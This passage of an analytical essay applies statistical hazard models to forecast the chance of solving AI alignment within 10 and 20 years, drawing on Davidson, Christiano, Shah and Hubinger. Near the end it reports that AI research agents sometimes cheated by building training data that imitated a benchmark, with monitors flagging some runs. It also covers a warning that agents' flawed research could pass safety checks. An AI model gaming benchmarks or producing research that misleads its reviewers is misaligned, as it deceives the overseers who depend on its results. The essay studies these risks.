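The closest equivalent of a restart in research is a new group that takes up a problem without adopting its predecessors' approach. This could help if the earlier work failed because of a bad early choice. It would not help in the two-rate example, where the hazard falls because the problem probably has a low solution rate whoever works on it. A new group taking over after 20 years would have the same 12.5% chance as the old one of solving the problem in the next 10 years.

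## Ten- and twenty-year probabilities for alignment

As an illustration, alignment can be treated like the running example, a problem still open after 20 years, although people dispute when work on alignment began and what would count as solving it. The models then give a 3% to 39% chance of a solution in the next 10 years and a 6% to 63% chance in the next 20.

| Model | Effective hazard at year 20 | Chance in next 10 years | Chance in next 20 years |
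|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, known rate of 5% a year | 5.00% | 39.3% | 63.2% |
| Gott's rule, or the time-invariant Laplace rule | 5.00% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Laplace's rule with yearly trials | 4.76% | 32.3% | 48.8% |
| Two steps, each with a known rate of 5% a year | 2.50% | 24.2% | 44.8% |
| Gamma, α = 1 and β = 20 | 2.50% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Pareto, α = ½ | 2.50% | 18.4% | 29.3% |
| Rate of 10% or 0.5%, equally likely at the start | 1.74% | 12.5% | 19.5% |
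| Log-uniform difficulty, up to 1,000 years | 1.28% | 10.4% | 17.7% |
| Exponential, known rate of 1% a year | 1.00% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Gamma, α = 1 and β = 100 | 0.83% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Exponential, half-life of 117 years | 0.59% | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Davidson's central values for AGI | 0.31% | 3.0% | 5.9% |

The gamma model with β = 100 describes a forecaster who initially gave even odds that the problem would take more than a century. The 117-year half-life comes from mathematical conjectures listed on Wikipedia. None of these figures depends on any information about alignment except its age.

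The forecasts mostly follow the effective hazard at year 20, but three models with the same hazard of 2.5% a year have 20-year forecasts ranging from 29.3% to 44.8%. The two-step model has the highest forecast because its hazard is still rising, and the Pareto curve with α = ½ has the lowest because its hazard falls fastest.

### What past failure contributes

A forecast probability can be low because 20 years without a solution have already lowered the hazard rate, or because the rate will keep falling until the end of the forecast period. These two effects can be separated by comparing models that have one number in common but differ in the rest.

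If forecasters agree that the hazard is 5% a year today, the ten-year chance is 39.3% under the exponential model and 33.3% under the gamma model with α = 1. If they agree only that the average rate was 5% at the start, the gamma figure drops to 20.0%, because 20 years without a solution have since lowered the estimated rate.

With α = 1, the hazard has fallen from 5% to 2.5% a year by year 20. If it then stayed at 2.5%, the chance of a solution would be 22.1% within the next 10 years and 39.3% within the next 20. Past failure lowers the ten-year forecast by 17 percentage points, from 39.3% to 22.1%, and the expected further decline in the hazard lowers it by only 2 more. For the twenty-year forecast, the corresponding reductions are 24 and 6 points.

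Past failure lowers the gamma model's forecast less when the starting average is low. At year 20, with a starting average of 1% a year, the exponential model gives a 9.5% chance of a solution in the next 10 years, and the gamma model with α = 1 gives 7.7%. For short horizons, the exponential forecast is larger by a factor of about 1 + rt0/α, where r is the starting average and t0 is the elapsed time. At year 20 with α = 1, this factor is 2 for a starting average of 5% and 1.2 for a starting average of 1%.

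### How much the choice of distribution matters

In an appendix to his report on AGI, Davidson argues that a different distribution would have changed his forecast by less than a factor of two if he had kept the same views on how hard AGI looked at the outset, how much to learn from failure, and how fast research inputs will grow.

This condition excludes the largest differences in the alignment table. An exponential model and a gamma model with the same starting average imply different amounts of learning from failure, so on Davidson's terms they have different inputs. He also offers a version of his claim that is easier to test, in which the forecaster fixes the chance of success within the first 100 years. The next table applies this version to a problem that is still open at year 20, with that chance set first at 25% and then at 90%. Each cell gives the 10-year forecast, then the 20-year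 one.

| Model | 25% chance in the first 100 years | 90% chance in the first 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps with the same known rate | 1.8% / 4.2% | 17.4% / 34.0% |
| Exponential | 2.8% / 5.6% | 20.6% / 36.9% |
| Gamma, α = 1 | 3.0% / 5.9% | 24.3% / 39.1% |
| Gamma, α = ½ | 3.2% / 6.1% | 17.7% / 28.4% |

Within each column, forecasts for the same horizon differ by less than a factor of two, so the claim holds for these models. Forecasts in the second column are about five to ten times those in the first. A forecaster with a firm view about the first century can therefore choose almost any of these curves, but few people would claim such a view about alignment.

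One of Davidson's comparisons supports his claim less than it appears to. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, he gives the chance of AGI by 2036 as 8.9% with one virtual success and 15% with a known, constant chance per year. He gives it as 16% under a uniform distribution, in which AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the 100 years after 1956. But that 16% is the chance as seen from 1956. By the end of 2020, 64 of the 100 years had passed without AGI, so the chance for the next 16 years was 16/36, or 44%, about five times his 8.9%.

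The error has little effect on Davidson's central case. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the corrected uniform figure is 6.8%, compared with 4.2% for one virtual success. Davidson also rejects uniform distributions unless the forecaster has a reason to expect success by some final date, and a uniform distribution at 1/100 a year implies certain success by 2056. But the correction shows that confidence in a deadline can change a forecast by far more than a factor of two.

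He allows one other exception, for a model in which the forecast period is unusually favourable or unfavourable. He thought such a model would be unreasonable for someone who knew only the inputs to AI research. But a forecaster who thinks AI agents are about to speed up alignment research has a reason to treat the next 10 years as unusually favourable.

### Averaging several models

A forecaster who finds several models plausible can give each a weight and average their forecasts. The weights should change as the problem remains open, for the same reason that the weights on different rates do. Davidson illustrates this with a button that has either an 80% or a 1% chance of popping at each press, depending on a single coin toss. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the 80% setting becomes much less likely, and the chance of a pop on the next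 press falls to 14.3%.

Davidson at first thought updating the weights was optional, but changed his mind after working through a second button, which is equally likely to have a 50% chance of popping at each press or no chance at all. Someone who always kept the weights equal would give each press a 25% chance of a pop, and so a 58% chance of at least one pop in the first three presses. This contradicts their belief that there is a 50% chance the button can never pop.

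Suppose a forecaster initially gave equal weight to Laplace's rule with yearly trials, the gamma model with α = 1 and β = 100, and the exponential model with a 117-year half-life. Bayes' rule then updates the weights according to the probability of 20 years without a solution under each model.

| Model | Chance of 20 years without a solution | Weight at year 20 | Chance in next 10 years | Chance in next 20 years |
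|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 4.8% | 2.7% | 32.3% | 48.8% |
| Gamma, α = 1 and β = 100 | 83.3% | 47.1% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Exponential, half-life of 117 years | 88.8% | 50.2% | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Average with updated weights | | | 7.4% | 13.7% |
| Average with equal weights | | | 15.2% | 24.7% |

Updating the weights halves the ten-year probability. Laplace's rule implied only a 1 in 21 chance that the problem would stay open for 20 years, so it now has very little weight. The other two models gave this outcome probabilities similar to each other, so their relative weights hardly change.

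The updated average is correct only if the forecaster would have chosen equal weights before the 20 years began. If the forecaster chooses equal weights today, after considering the 20 years without a solution, updating would count that evidence twice. The right forecasts would then be 15.2% for ten years and 24.7% for twenty.

The forecaster can't include the time-invariant Laplace rule directly in this kind of average, because its prior has an infinite total and so gives no comparable probability that the problem is still unsolved at year 20. The forecaster would first have to set a highest plausible rate, and the rule's updated weight would depend on that choice.

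The average can also include the possibility that alignment has no solution. If this fourth option starts with the same weight as each of the other three, its weight rises from 25% to 36% by year 20, because failure is certain if there is no solution. The ten- and twenty-year forecasts then fall to 4.7% and 8.7%.

### Quick or nearly impossible

Any average of rates depends on how many problems have moderate rates. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2019 that few clean problems are solvable but very slow to solve. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he considers randomly generated algorithm problems. He says many are impossible, many of the possible ones take a year of effort, and many of the rest take 10 or 100 years. He mentions factoring numbers as an exception, where researchers have gradually improved their methods over a long time.

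Christiano therefore thinks that early failure is weak evidence of difficulty. A researcher who makes a few failed attempts at a problem may still solve it after 10 years of effort. Christiano estimated the chance of solving alignment on paper, in advance, at one in three or higher. He gave no date, so this figure can't be compared with the 10- and 20-year forecasts.

The summary that AI Impacts published with the interview says that many algorithm problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives the limit as 10 years in his newsletter's summary of the same interview. A problem that has been open for 20 years is probably impossible if the limit is 10 years, but may just need more time if it is 100.

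Shah agrees with Christiano about clean problems but doubts that alignment is one, because nobody has stated it formally without using intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something". He concludes that alignment is messier and may take longer to solve. Christiano also expects messy problems to need more work, but thinks they are less likely to be impossible.

Neither of them gives weights for the different kinds of problem, but illustrative weights show how their views affect a forecast. For a clean problem, suppose there is a 40% chance that it is impossible, a 30% chance of a rate that gives an average wait of one year, a 20% chance of an average wait of 10 years, and a 10% chance of 100 years. For a messy problem, suppose the corresponding chances are 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%.

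| Years of steady effort without a solution | Clean problem: chance in next 10 / 20 years | Messy problem: chance in next 10 / 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.6% / 49.1% | 33.7% / 45.0% |
| 5 | 14.2% / 20.1% | 21.2% / 32.2% |
| 20 | 4.9% / 7.5% | 11.7% / 19.9% |

At the start, the clean problem is more likely to be solved. After 20 years of steady effort, the messy problem is more than twice as likely to be solved in the next 10 years, because a clean problem that was easy would almost certainly have been solved already. By then, the clean problem has a 79% chance of being impossible. Shah's objection therefore lowers the estimated chance of solving a new problem soon, but raises it for a problem people have already worked on for a long time.

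Which row fits alignment depends on how much work people have done on it. In 2019, Christiano called it "a problem almost no one cares about". If effort has grown by 20% a year, the work done in the past 20 years equals only about five years of work at today's level. The second row would then be the better guide, if effort stays at that level. It gives a clean problem a 14.2% chance of being solved in 10 years, about three times the third row's figure. Christiano's optimism about early failure is compatible with the third row's low probabilities because they apply to different amounts of effort.

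Christiano notes that there may be no perfectly scalable method for turning any AI system into an aligned one, but that developers might still succeed almost all the time. Whether this would count as solving alignment depends on how "solving" is defined.

Supporters of a more extreme version of the quick-or-impossible view think that people notice most flaws in an AI system within minutes or never, because they either know what to look for or they don't. If they are right, waiting 50 years instead of six months would reveal very little more. Opponents reply that people can find a flaw without understanding its cause. For example, a visitor may notice that the rooms far from an air conditioner are strangely hot without knowing why.

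The opponents start from the Jeffreys prior, which corresponds to α = ½. Under this prior, a flaw that has gone unnoticed for six months has a 90% chance of being found by year 50. Supporters answer that a realistic prior should also put some weight on a rate of exactly zero. If a coin lands heads 50 times in a row, they would think it more likely to have two heads than to have a 1% chance of landing tails. That preference comes mostly from the prior, since a coin with a 1% chance of tails would still land heads 50 times in a row about 61% of the time.

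Putting weight on a zero rate explains why people never find some flaws, but not why they would find all the others quickly. To reduce the 90% to 5% using only a zero rate, the forecaster would need to be 94% sure at month six that the flaw was undetectable. Otherwise, the forecaster needs a separate reason to think that moderate rates are rare, as does anyone who claims that alignment must be either easy or nearly impossible.

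### One problem or several

Alignment may also consist of several problems that all need solutions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) divides it into two. Outer alignment is the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check.

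If two parts of the alignment problem have each been open for 20 years, the time-invariant Laplace rule gives each a 33.3% chance of being solved in the next 10 years. If the parts are also independent, the chance of solving both is 11.1% in 10 years and 25% in 20. With three such parts, the chances would be 3.7% and 12.5%. Davidson finds a similar effect for AGI, where applying Laplace's rule to one, two or three unfinished parts gives a 20%, 4% or 0.8% chance of success by 2036.

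He warns that independence is a strong assumption. If researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 parts, those successes would not raise the model's probability of solving the last three. In practice, a method that solved outer alignment might help with inner alignment, or its success might be evidence that both were easier than they looked.

Splitting a problem into parts also shouldn't change the forecaster's view of the whole, so Davidson raises the first-trial probability for each part as the number of parts grows. To keep a 25% chance of complete success in the first century, he uses 1/300 a year for a single problem and 1/100 for each of two parts. At year 20, the single problem has a 3.0% chance of being solved in the next 10 years. The two-part problem has a 2.7% chance if the forecaster doesn't know whether either part is finished, but only 0.6% if both are known to be unfinished.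 The forecast therefore depends much less on the number of parts than on whether the forecaster knows how many remain.

### Assessments of alignment's difficulty

Researchers who study alignment have evidence besides the age of the problem. In 2019, Christiano expected to learn from more powerful AI systems, for instance by seeing how well simple oversight works and whether models deceive their developers. Researchers have now had several years of such evidence, and some have become more optimistic.

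According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (early 2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can learn from repeated failures. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

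Dalrymple's estimate does not give the probability of solving alignment, because it is conditional on no further progress on the problem. The risk could be low without further progress because existing methods are nearly sufficient, in which case the forecaster should raise the hazard rate. It could also be low because people could avoid extinction without a full solution, and then the estimate is little help in predicting when anyone will solve alignment.

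Other researchers in the article say that nobody has yet faced the hardest part. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, says that alignment work is still "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that basic methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people supervise AI, have worked better than he expected, but he expects many things to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

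Hubinger rates the difficulty of alignment on a scale devised by Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. Hubinger places alignment at or below the steam engine if it only requires training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. He thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that researchers have seen little evidence against this.

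One of his reasons is that developers have done little training on tasks that require a model to pursue real-world goals over long periods. He expects such training to reward gathering resources and seeking power. In early 2024, he gave a 20–25% chance that this kind of training would be a catastrophic problem, and in late 2025 he still considered it the most worrying of the three problems he had listed. By then he had lowered his estimate of the chance that misalignment would arise from pre-training alone, in which a model learns to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

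If researchers could not properly attempt the hardest part before such systems existed, the last 20 years are weak evidence about its difficulty. Suppose the forecaster uses the gamma model with α = 1 and β = 20 for this part alone, and researchers can start on it in five years. The chance of a solution is then 20% in the next 10 years and 42.9% in the next 20. If the forecaster instead counts the past 20 years as failures and assumes work continues from today, the chances are 20% and 33.3%. The ten-year figures are equal because the five-year delay cancels the benefit of starting without a record of failure, but the delay matters less over 20 years.

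### Automated alignment research

Evidence that AI can do alignment research is directly relevant to the solution rate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of failure to reduce, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models, and used the benchmark scores to improve their next attempts.

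For all ten failures, the method with the best score also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human method on all seven. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human method. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

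Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The best agent method had the highest score of roughly 150, so chance probably inflated that score. The agents sometimes cheated, for example by building training data that imitated a benchmark. Monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the team excluded those runs.

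Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures in advance and reported results for all of them, which sets their work apart from many announcements about AI-assisted mathematics. But reducing a failure on a benchmark does not solve alignment, and it would not count as a solution in a hazard model. The team chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and contrasts them with problems such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to judge. Hubinger considers measurable failures the easier part of alignment.

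If alignment has an easier part and a harder part, faster work on the easier part has a limited effect. In the independent two-part example, the chance of solving both within 10 years was 11.1%. If agents solved one part today, that chance would rise to 33.3%, which is the chance of solving the other part within 10 years. Any further gain would require faster progress on the part that is hard to measure.

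*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this part is also the most dangerous. Even agents that don't intend sabotage are likely to produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors, and people may find these errors harder to detect than those in human research. The research could then pass extensive checks and indicate that a new model is safe when it is catastrophically unsafe. The paper proposes testing agents on completed research problems whose results they could not have seen in training, and breaking difficult judgements into parts that people can evaluate more easily.

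Such errors could cancel the benefit of a jump in the solution rate. Under the time-invariant Laplace rule, tripling every possible rate would raise the ten-year chance of a solution from 33.3% to 60%. Suppose half of the solutions produced at the faster rate are wrong and nobody can tell which. If work stops at the first apparent solution, the chance of stopping at a correct one within ten years is 30%, slightly below the original 33.3%, and the chance of stopping at a wrong one is also 30%. If reviewers catch every error and work continues, correct solutions arrive at 1.5 times the original rate, and the ten-year chance of a correct one is 42.9%.
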